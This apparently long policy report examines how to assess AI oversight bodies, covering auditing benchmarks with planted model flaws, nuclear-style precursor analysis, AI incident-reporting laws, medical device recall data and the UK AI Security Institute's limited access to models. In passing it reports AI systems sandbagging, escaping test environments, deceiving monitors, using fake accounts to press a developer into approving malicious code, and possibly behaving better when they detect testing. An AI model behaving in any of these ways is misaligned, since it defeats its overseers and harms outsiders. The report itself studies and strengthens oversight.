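Tests on sound models show how common false alarms can be. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a model with no planted behaviour. When the model had been asked direct questions, the auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 8% of the time, and it usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged. Two other ways of prompting the model raised the auditor's success rate to about half.

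The exercise closest to a medical regulator's work is in *How to train your model organism*, by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026). They trained models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to give Asian patients low doses. They used pairs of medical questions that differed only in whether the relevant detail about the patient appeared. An AI auditor then examined 163 of the models. It did best on racial bias and worst on age bias, and it did much better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the patient's race, sex or age. A regulator that relied on written reasoning could miss a bias that the reasoning leaves out, so it should also change one patient detail at a time and see whether the answer changes.

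### How planted flaws differ from real ones

A detection rate for planted flaws is useful only if real flaws are about as hard to find. In AuditBench, the rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

Many planted flaws are probably too easy to find. Researchers usually add them by briefly training a finished model on one subject. This leaves traces in the model's internal activity that an auditor can read, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 models with seven training methods and found that the more realistic methods often made the behaviour harder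 to detect from a model's internal workings. A regulator that does well on standard planted flaws might do worse on flaws that arise during a company's ordinary training.

But planted flaws can also be too hard to find. In the sandbagging exercise, one team was trying to fool the other, so it resembled a dishonest developer more than a careless one. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that had learned to sandbag by accident might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning. Since planted flaws can be easier or harder to find than real ones, an assessor should plant flaws by several methods and report the results for each.

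The auditing set-up also affects the results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to score how readily models cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model a sample of real code, the average score for one target model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of how the target had behaved in a related test, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case. A regulator that changed its set-up between two years could therefore appear to find far more or fewer faults in the same products. To compare results over time, the assessor should rerun some old cases with the new set-up.

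An assessor can also test an AI regulator on real flaws. Unlike a factory's pollution, which changes between visits, approved software can be stored as an exact copy. If doctors discover a year later that the product misses tumours in patients with dense lungs, the assessor can give the stored copy to examiners who have not heard about the problem. This shows whether the regulator's current methods would find a naturally occurring flaw. The test leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered, so it should only supplement planted flaws and random inspections.

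## Measuring outcomes when harms are rare and late

Finding flaws matters only if it prevents harm, so an assessor will also want to count the harm. But the worst failures happen so rarely that a regulator can do its job badly for many years without one. Lesser harms, such as missed tumours, are common enough to count but can take years to be discovered.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster each year is 5% under good oversight and 10% under poor oversight. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 77% (0.95⁵) under good oversight and 59% (0.90⁵) under poor oversight. After five such years, someone who initially thought a country's oversight was equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance that it is good at only 57%.

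Each clean year multiplies the odds in favour of good oversight by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 56 clean years (ln 20 / ln(0.95/0.90) = 55.4, rounded up). Even under good oversight, the chance of 56 clean years in a row is about 6%. A single disaster is weak evidence too, because in any one year it is only twice as likely under poor oversight as under good.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. If 300 approved devices have had no serious failure, the true rate could still be 1%. The rule overstates the possible failure rate when n is small, so it is better to solve the equation exactly. For five years without a disaster, the exact solution gives a yearly chance of disaster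 as high as 45%.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 hospitals run identical copies of the X-ray software, a hidden fault in one copy is in all of them, so their clean record is much weaker evidence than a clean record from 300 independent trials.

### Turning near misses into probabilities

A precursor event is a near miss or smaller failure that shares causes with a serious accident and happens more often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began analysing such events systematically after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method.

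Nuclear plants have to report certain events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as the failure of a safety system. A contractor uses a list of criteria to screen out about 85% of the reports. NRC analysts examine the rest, using a computer model of the plant when necessary. The model contains the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core and the probability of each failure. The analyst changes the model to match the event, for example by marking a pump as broken, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well.

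A hypothetical nuclear plant has a 1% chance of losing its outside power supply in any three months. It has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the operators have a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the core is damaged.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary months | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |
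| One generator broken for three months | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outside power fails while one generator is broken | 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The NRC counts broken equipment as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million, so the broken generator qualifies easily. An event that reaches one in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The example leaves out failures with a shared cause, such as bad fuel in both generators, but the NRC tries to include them in its models.

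During a storm in 1996, a transformer short-circuited and cut off outside power to the Catawba nuclear plant while one emergency generator was unavailable. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. It put the chance at 6 in 1,000 for Davis-Besse in 2002, where the reactor vessel head was cracked and degraded and the plant had other faults. Neither event damaged the core, so a record of accidents would leave out both.

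In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports and analysed 24 of them as possible precursors, of which nine qualified, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A tenth precursor, a generator failure at the Waterford plant, came from an inspection finding because the plant had issued no event report. No event at a commercial nuclear power plant met the criteria for the NRC's list of "abnormal occurrences" in the 2025 financial year, according to the Federal Register (2026). Precursor counts therefore give an assessor something to study in years without accidents.

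A simple count can still mislead. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the risk. An assessor should therefore add up the probabilities as well as count the events.

The NRC also found no statistically significant increase over the decade and took this as a sign that its oversight "remain[s] effective". That reading is generous, because 74 events are too few to detect anything but a large change. Even a rise from 30 events in the first five years to 44 in the next five, an increase of almost half, would not have been statistically significant. A flat trend also doesn't show whether the NRC or the plants' own managers deserve the credit.

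### What an AI version would count

For the X-ray software, a useful precursor is a tumour that the software missed and a radiologist caught. Suppose a trial has shown that radiologists catch 80% of the tumours the software misses. If hospitals report 40 such catches, the software probably missed about 50 tumours, and about ten patients probably went home undiagnosed. The 80% is a conversion factor that turns a count of near misses into an estimate of harm. A regulator can measure this rate by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans.

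For the most advanced AI models, people have proposed what to count but not how to convert it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests that companies and outside testers report four kinds of finding:

- dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- signs that a model is escaping control, such as copying itself elsewhere or avoiding oversight
- security failures, such as the theft of a model
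- hidden backdoors, or goals that differ from the ones the developer intended

AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

To turn one of these escapes into a probability of disaster, an analyst would need to know how often agents get the opportunity, how likely the next safeguard is to fail, and how likely an escaped agent is to do serious damage. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these. The failures may also share a cause, since a model that can deceive one monitor may well deceive the next. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent, as in the generator example, could then make the risk look far smaller than it is. AI developers replace their models within months, so they don't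 have the decades of records that nuclear analysts have on pumps and generators. Mehta proposes numerical safety scores for AI models but describes some of the weights in them as "illustrative placeholders".

Until better figures exist, an AI regulator could sort incidents by how many working safeguards remained. An agent that escaped its test environment but had no internet access would go in a different group from one caught only because an engineer happened to notice it. This would keep a few very close calls from being lost among hundreds of trivial reports, though it would not give the probability of a disaster.

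### Why more reports may be good news

Incident reports are as ambiguous as recorded violations. If companies report 10% of 1,000 incidents one year and 25% of 800 the next, reports double from 100 to 200 even though incidents fell by a fifth. Airlines likewise disclosed more of their mistakes once the FAA offered them protection from fines. Giving a regulator a target of fewer reports would therefore encourage it to make reporting harder.

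New laws will soon produce the first official counts for advanced AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
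- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

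Only the last of these covers near misses. A developer would not have to report the theft of its model weights if nobody was hurt, or an agent that broke out of a test environment without deceiving anyone or causing injury. California will therefore collect reports mainly on the rarest events, and an assessor can learn least from those.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that spent six weeks deciding whether an event qualified could therefore still meet the deadline.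 Reports in both states must include the date of the incident, so officials can calculate the full delay between incident and report.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Mehta points out that the act largely leaves out tools that companies build only for their own use, although they often use their most capable models internally first. California requires reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. The UK has no mandatory reporting for such models, one of ten gaps that the committee of MPs listed in the country's AI safety framework.

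The public will see little of this information. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and parts of even the versions sent to legislators may be redacted as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will not publish a company-by-company record. Its emergency services office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information", according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. A summary with no incidents, or only one or two, would not show that the models are safe.

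### Making incident counts comparable

Incident reports are more useful to a regulator when companies have less discretion over what to report. Mandatory categories should describe events that anyone can recognise, such as any unauthorised copying of model weights or any agent reaching a network it was not supposed to. Companies then don't have to judge whether an event increased catastrophic risk. The categories should stay the same from year to year, or the regulator should publish figures under both the old and new definitions when it changes them.

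Reports also need an exposure count, which measures how much use could have led to an incident. If hospitals report 60 missed tumours in 2 million scans one year and 90 in 6 million the next, the number of missed tumours has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 30 per million scans to 15. For AI agents, exposure might be the number of tasks or the hours they worked without supervision. The incident reports that California and New York require do not include such a figure, so they won't be enough to calculate a rate.

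The assessor can estimate the share of incidents that companies report by comparing their reports with insurance claims and lawsuits. Employees may also know about incidents that were never disclosed outside the company. Suppose companies report 20 of the 50 serious incidents that appear in claims and lawsuits one year (40%) and 35 of 50 the next (70%). The total number of reports should then rise by three-quarters, even if nothing has become more dangerous.

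These lists also have gaps. Lawsuits can take years, insurers see only the harm they cover, and neither will reveal a near miss that cost nobody money. Whistleblowers might, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's protection covers only certain catastrophic risks above a high threshold of harm. Employees who report a smaller incident may not be protected unless the incident shows that the company also broke the new law. The law gives no protection from retaliation to outside firms that test models.

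### Following each year's approvals

When harm is late but not very rare, an assessor can measure it directly with a decision cohort, which is all the cases a regulator decided in one period. The assessor checks every case in the cohort at fixed times after its decision, such as one, three and five years. The assessor compares cohorts at the same age because older products have had more time to cause harm.

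In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's database of recalls up to November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). This figure understates the eventual rate because many of the devices were new. After adjusting for the devices' age, they estimated that 3.4% have a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

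The adjustment, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, divides time into short periods. For each period, it calculates the share of devices still under observation that were not recalled, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose four of 100 devices are recalled in their first year. Only 50 of the others have been on sale for two full years, and two of those are recalled in their second year. The share without a recall after two years is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92, so about 8% have been recalled. Dividing all six recalls by the 100 devices would give only 6%.

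The next table applies this to an invented regulator that approves 200 devices a year. The figures for the 2020 cohort use the rates that Lee and colleagues found, and those for the other cohorts are made up. The assessor is writing at the end of 2025.

| Year of approval | Recalled within one year | Within three years | Within five years | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
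| 2022 | 8 | 15 | Not yet known | 15 |
| 2024 | 14 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 14 |

The totals suggest a slight improvement, but devices from 2024 had twice as many recalls in their first year as devices from 2020. This is a reason to look at the 2024 files, but it doesn't prove leniency, because numbers this small could double by chance.

A short follow-up would miss much of the harm. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after approval, and a quarter after about three years. The real delays are probably longer, since some recalls of recent devices had yet to happen.

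The two studies cover similar devices, but one found 60 with recalls and the other 43. Lee and colleagues had about three more months of data and 47 more devices, which probably explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from how each team matched recalls to devices. An assessor should define a recall before looking at the results, or a regulator could choose the definition that suits it.

### What a recall can reveal about a decision

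A recall, like a new warning on a drug, does not always mean the regulator should have refused the product. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by cause. The largest group, 42%, involved software design, which a careful examiner might have caught. Another 7% involved process control, meaning faults in how a company made the device, which are harder to foresee from an application. In 23% of cases, the company was still investigating the cause. For each recall, independent experts should judge whether the evidence on file when the regulator made its decision would have revealed the problem.

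The cohorts can also show whether a regulator asks for enough evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) first compiled the data that Ren and colleagues used, in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They found that about 56% of the 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA approved them. Companies later recalled 2.6% of the devices with such a study and 7.8% of those whose documents stated there was none.

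The gap shrinks after adjustment for other differences, so the case for demanding more studies is weaker than it looks. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one. The plausible ranges, roughly 1–13% and 2–17%, overlap almost completely. But their adjustment may hide part of the real effect, because it includes problems that users reported after the device went on sale, and weak evidence may be why those problems occurred. Lee and colleagues made fewer adjustments and found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a range of 1.6 to 4.7.

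Recalls also depend on somebody looking for faults. Public companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their products have more users, who notice more faults. A regulator that discouraged recalls would score very well on this measure, so the assessor needs a second outcome that neither the regulator nor the company controls. For the X-ray software, researchers could check a cancer registry to see which patients with an "all clear" had a tumour two years later.

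How quickly companies fix a problem also matters. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls in their data were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. As with the troubled US thrifts, finding a fault did not ensure that anyone fixed it.

The cohort should also include refused and withdrawn applications, because a cohort of approved products can only reveal false approvals. The assessor could check whether another country approved the same product and how it performed there. If hospitals abroad used a refused cancer detector for five years with good results, the refusal was probably a mistake.

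### Scoring the regulator's forecasts

If a verdict takes five years, the officials responsible may have left by then. An assessor can make the verdict more informative by asking the regulator to write down in advance how likely each product is to fail. Many regulators will already know some of this, since an examiner who approves a product has at least a rough idea of its risks.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how accurate such forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and no failure counts as 0. A perfect score is 0. Suppose the regulator makes forecasts for four products.

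| Product | Forecast chance of a serious fault in two years | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No fault | 0.01 |
| B | 10% | No fault | 0.01 |
| C | 20% | No fault | 0.04 |
| D | 60% | Fault | 0.16 |

The average is 0.055. Someone who knew only that one product in four fails, and gave each a 25% chance of failing, would score 0.188, so the regulator clearly knew something about the individual products.

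Lower scores are better, and examiners get their lowest expected score by forecasting the probability they actually believe. If an examiner believes the chance of a fault is 20%, forecasting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16. Forecasting 0% to look confident gives 0.20, and forecasting 50% to look cautious gives 0.25.

Scoring forecasts works badly for disasters. If one product in 100 fails and the regulator forecasts a 0% chance of failure for all of them, it scores 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, without showing any skill. The assessor should compare the regulator's score with what it would get by forecasting the average failure rate for every product. The assessor should also ask for forecasts of more common events, such as whether a company will recall the product within three years or whether an independent retest will find a serious flaw. A separate body has to decide what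 happened, because an examiner who forecast a fault might be too quick to declare one.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If the regulator puts the chance of a fault in Product D at 60%, it should act. Suppose it makes the company retrain the software and no fault appears. The forecast then has a squared error of 0.36, which counts against the regulator even though it prevented the problem.

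The solution is for the examiner to forecast the probability of a fault twice, once assuming the regulator does nothing and once assuming it imposes the condition. The examiner might write 60% and 5%. If the company retrains the software, the assessor scores only the 5%, which gives a squared error of 0.0025 when no fault appears. The 60% remains untested because nobody will see how Product D would have performed without the change. An examiner could exaggerate such forecasts to make every intervention look valuable. Checking them requires a comparison with similar products where the regulator did not intervene.

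### Measuring the difference that oversight makes

Random inspections make that comparison possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries in California, some of which the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection. It compared 409 of those picked with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked.

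Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 40%). Both intervals are converted from the study's logarithmic scale. Levine and colleagues also checked whether inspections hurt the businesses, and found no evidence of lower employment, sales or credit ratings, or of more closures. An assessor should also measure harm to businesses, in order to detect excessive strictness as well as leniency.

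The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims rather than inspectors' records, so a regulator could not have produced this result just by writing up more violations.

The study falls short of a randomised experiment because the researchers did not know the full list from which the regulator had drawn the inspected workplaces. They had to build the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely. A regulator can get better evidence simply by saving the whole list before it draws the names. The same researchers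 later ran a large randomised trial of federal inspections at especially hazardous workplaces, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

Some AI regulators could also use lotteries to decide whom to inspect. A medical regulator that can visit only 100 of the 1,000 hospitals using AI diagnostic software could choose them at random, then compare missed diagnoses at those 100 with the other 900. A bank supervisor could randomly choose which lenders' credit models to audit this year and which to audit next year. A data protection authority could randomly offer audits to some of the companies that want one. These lotteries deprive nobody of protection, because the regulator could not have reached everyone at once. The medical regulator should still go straight to any hospital where it has a specific report of danger.

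The groups have to be large if the harm is rare. Suppose inspections halve the share of hospitals with a serious AI failure each year, from 10% to 5%. A study would need about 430 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Studies of common outcomes, such as the rate of missed tumours, need fewer hospitals because each hospital contributes many cases.

Random assignment is much harder for decisions about whether to approve a product. A regulator cannot reasonably approve a device it thinks is dangerous to see what happens, although it could randomly give some borderline applications a second examiner and follow both groups for several years. For the most advanced AI models, the main obstacle is that there are only a handful of developers. They also copy each other's methods, and a disaster at one could affect everyone, including the users of the others.

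## Assessing an AI safety institute that cannot refuse a release

Most of the measures so far are based on a regulator's decisions, but an AI safety institute does not decide applications. The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation within government. It tests advanced models with the permission of the companies that develop them, and those companies can release a model whatever the institute finds. An institute can therefore be lenient by keeping quiet about what it finds to avoid losing access.

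### Why a regulator's measures fit badly

If the institute tests a new model before its release and criminals later use it to shut down a hospital's computers, the institute may have missed the danger, the company may have released the model despite a warning, or the company may have altered the model after the tests. The harm is the same in every case, so tracking how a year's models turned out, as researchers have done with medical devices, would mostly measure the companies' conduct.

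The institute can still err by reassuring people about a dangerous model or by raising a false alarm about a safe one. Seeded tests can measure both errors, because they don't depend on the institute having the power to refuse a release. But they don't show whether the institute gets to see the models that matter, or whether anyone acts on what it finds.

The models an AI safety institute has tested and the partnerships it has signed are much easier to count, but both counts depend on companies' goodwill, which gives the companies some influence over the score. Suppose a developer releases five models a year and has a 90% chance of sharing each one with the institute. If a critical report would lower that chance to 60%, publishing it would mean an average of 1.5 fewer tests a year (5 × 0.3). A scorecard of tests and partnerships would count those lost tests against the institute and give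 it no credit for the report.

### What the institute's department counted

In 2025–26 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department has set aside £240 million for it over the four years from 2026–27, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026). That is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for the period, and averages £60 million a year.

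The report lists the institute's achievements mainly as counts. The institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers, grown to over 100 technical staff and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on what models can do in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The report also describes Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, as an international reference point.

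The department's formal indicator for "technology you can trust", the outcome that covers the institute's work, is the share of adults who say they came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. That share was 66% in mid-2025. The institute could prevent a catastrophe or miss one without changing this figure. None of the department's ten principal risks at the end of the year was specifically about advanced AI.

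The count of models is hardly more informative. The AI minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The annual report used almost the same figure nine months later, so the figure is probably a minimum that nobody updates. It also combines tests done before and after release, so an afternoon spent testing a model that anyone can download counts the same as a month spent testing an unreleased one.

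A target for the number of tests would also encourage less thorough tests. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a leading testing institute has warned that cheaper evaluations can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what a model can do. An institute could double its count by halving its effort on each model, and miss capabilities it would otherwise have found.

Individual tests are better evidence of the institute's value. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from its methods, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Those governments had no obvious reason to flatter the institute, though their interest does not prove that its results were right.

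During a later test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute learned something important about the model, but the test also had an unwelcome effect on someone outside the institute. A count of tests would include this one as a success, so the institute should also publish how often its tests affect outsiders.

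### Seventeen days, or thirty-two

Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model that can find security flaws in software, although the request treats an allied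 government's testers as a risk.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In their opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from Kelly's article about Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 32 days. The reversal permits companies to share their models but does not oblige them to.

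The institute's conduct does not appear to have caused any of this. If ministers had been scoring the institute on the number of models it tested, its score would have fallen because of a decision made in Washington.

The public also has little information with which to measure the institute's access to models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The government would not give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If ministers name models only when the institute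 has had access, outsiders will have to rely on leaks to learn when it has not.

### What MPs concluded

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee found gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, to verify companies' safety claims independently and to restrict or halt a model's use.

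In May 2024 an earlier committee of MPs had already expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach works for X-ray software, which has a medical regulator, but less well for a general model that can help with a cyberattack on any industry.

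The committee also found that the UK has not defined which harms or how much risk it will accept. An institute can report that a model completed a simulated attack, but it cannot say whether the model is too dangerous to release without that definition. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

The institute was slow to answer to Parliament. The committee asked in July 2026 to meet it, and by September the chair was complaining that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute then offered a date that fell in a parliamentary recess, but it did give evidence on 13 October. A body with no power over companies has to rely on informing the people who have that power, so an assessor could fairly record how long it takes to answer them.

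### The American and European counterparts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department of Commerce. It too tests models by agreement with companies and cannot block a release on its own authority. By July 2026, however, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The article also reports that the government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

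American testers may find it easier than British ones to get access to a model, because companies have reason to stay on good terms with the White House. The more important question in the US is whether the test results influence what the White House decides. An assessor would need to see what the testers reported and when, and compare it with the reasons officials gave for restricting a model.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the act as passed in 2024, the Commission can from August 2026 demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

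The AI Office still doesn't license models before release, so it has no approval rate to inflate. But it can let a serious breach pass or restrict a model that was safe enough, and an assessor can re-examine both kinds of decision as they would a medical regulator's. Unlike the British institute, the AI Office has powers it can use when a company ignores one of its findings, and it has to explain why if it doesn't use them.

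### The case for close partnership

The UK institute got early access to some of the world's most capable models by working in partnership with companies, without any law requiring it. An institute that treated every company as an opponent might soon have nothing to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. According to Computer Weekly, the AI minister described the work as testing leading systems with their developers to find and fix weaknesses "before they are widely used".

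A company that cooperates voluntarily can also offer more than a law is likely to specify. Its engineers can explain an odd result, supply a version of the model without its safeguards, and repair a flaw within days. A company under a legal order may provide only what the order demands.

British law has limited reach in any case. The committee notes that US and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay its launch there or not launch there at all.

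These are good reasons to protect the partnership, and the committee wants to strengthen it. But the evidence that companies fix flaws is weaker than the evidence that they give the institute access. Evidence of fixes comes mostly from ministers and sympathetic commentators, and the annual report's list of achievements omits how many serious flaws companies fixed and how many they left alone.

The government also has its own reasons to stay friendly with the companies. The press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's present name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help British AI testing and certification firms win business, which they admit would need a wider mandate. That might build useful expertise, but promoting an industry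 would give the institute another reason not to upset it.

The institute has not obviously given in to this pressure. It and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed publicly about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models had detected that they were being tested. The second explanation would make the good results much less reassuring.

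### Measures that fit an institute

The table sets out seven measures that would show whether the institute sees the right models, finds real problems and changes anything.

| Measure | Definition | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of all leading models released in a year that the institute asked for, and the share it received before release | The institute's dated requests, checked against public releases |
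| Testing time | Days between working access to the final version and its release | Access records and release dates |
| Repairs | Share of serious findings that the company fixed before release | A register of findings, with the results of retests |
| Decisions changed | Company or government decisions that differ from a plan recorded before the findings arrived | Company safety reports, ministers' papers and interviews |
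| Open disagreement | Share of serious disputes with companies that the institute publishes within six months | The institute's findings compared with companies' own assessments |
| Reproduction | Share of randomly chosen results that an outside team also obtains | Repeat tests by universities or other institutes |
| Warnings borne out | Accuracy of dated, specific warnings | Published warnings, judged later by a separate body |

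The definition of access covers all leading models because an institute can raise its success rate on its own requests by asking only for models it expects to get. If companies release 20 leading models and the institute asks for 12 and receives ten, its success rate is 83%, but it has seen only half the models. If companies release 20 again the next year and it receives all nine models it requests from its friendliest partners, its success rate rises to 100% while its coverage falls to 45%. Somebody outside the institute should decide which models count as leading, using criteria published in advance.

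An institute could also inflate its count of tested models with ones that anyone can download, since it needs nobody's permission to test them. It should still test these models, because their developers cannot recall them, but it should report tests done after release separately.

Each refusal needs a stated reason, so that readers can tell whether it came from a company's choice, a government's request or the institute's lack of staff. The government could address its concern about commercial secrets by waiting to name each model until three months after release, when the model's existence is no longer secret.

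A company might give the institute 30 days to test an early version of a model and two days to test the final one. The institute should report both figures, but only the two days count as testing time, because late training can introduce new faults or remove safeguards. The institute should also list the days for each model, because an average would hide the models it had little time to test.

The number of days an institute has to test a model is most useful for interpreting the institute's other results, since a clean report after two days should reassure people less than one after 30. More testing time is not always better, because a pointless delay keeps a useful model from the people who want it.

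The easiest way to inflate the share of reported flaws that a company fixes is to report trivial ones. If a company fixes four of ten serious flaws, the rate is 40%. Add 30 trivial flaws, all of them fixed, and the rate becomes 34 out of 40, or 85%. Outside experts should therefore grade how serious each finding is before they learn how the company responded, and the institute should retest the model instead of accepting the company's word.

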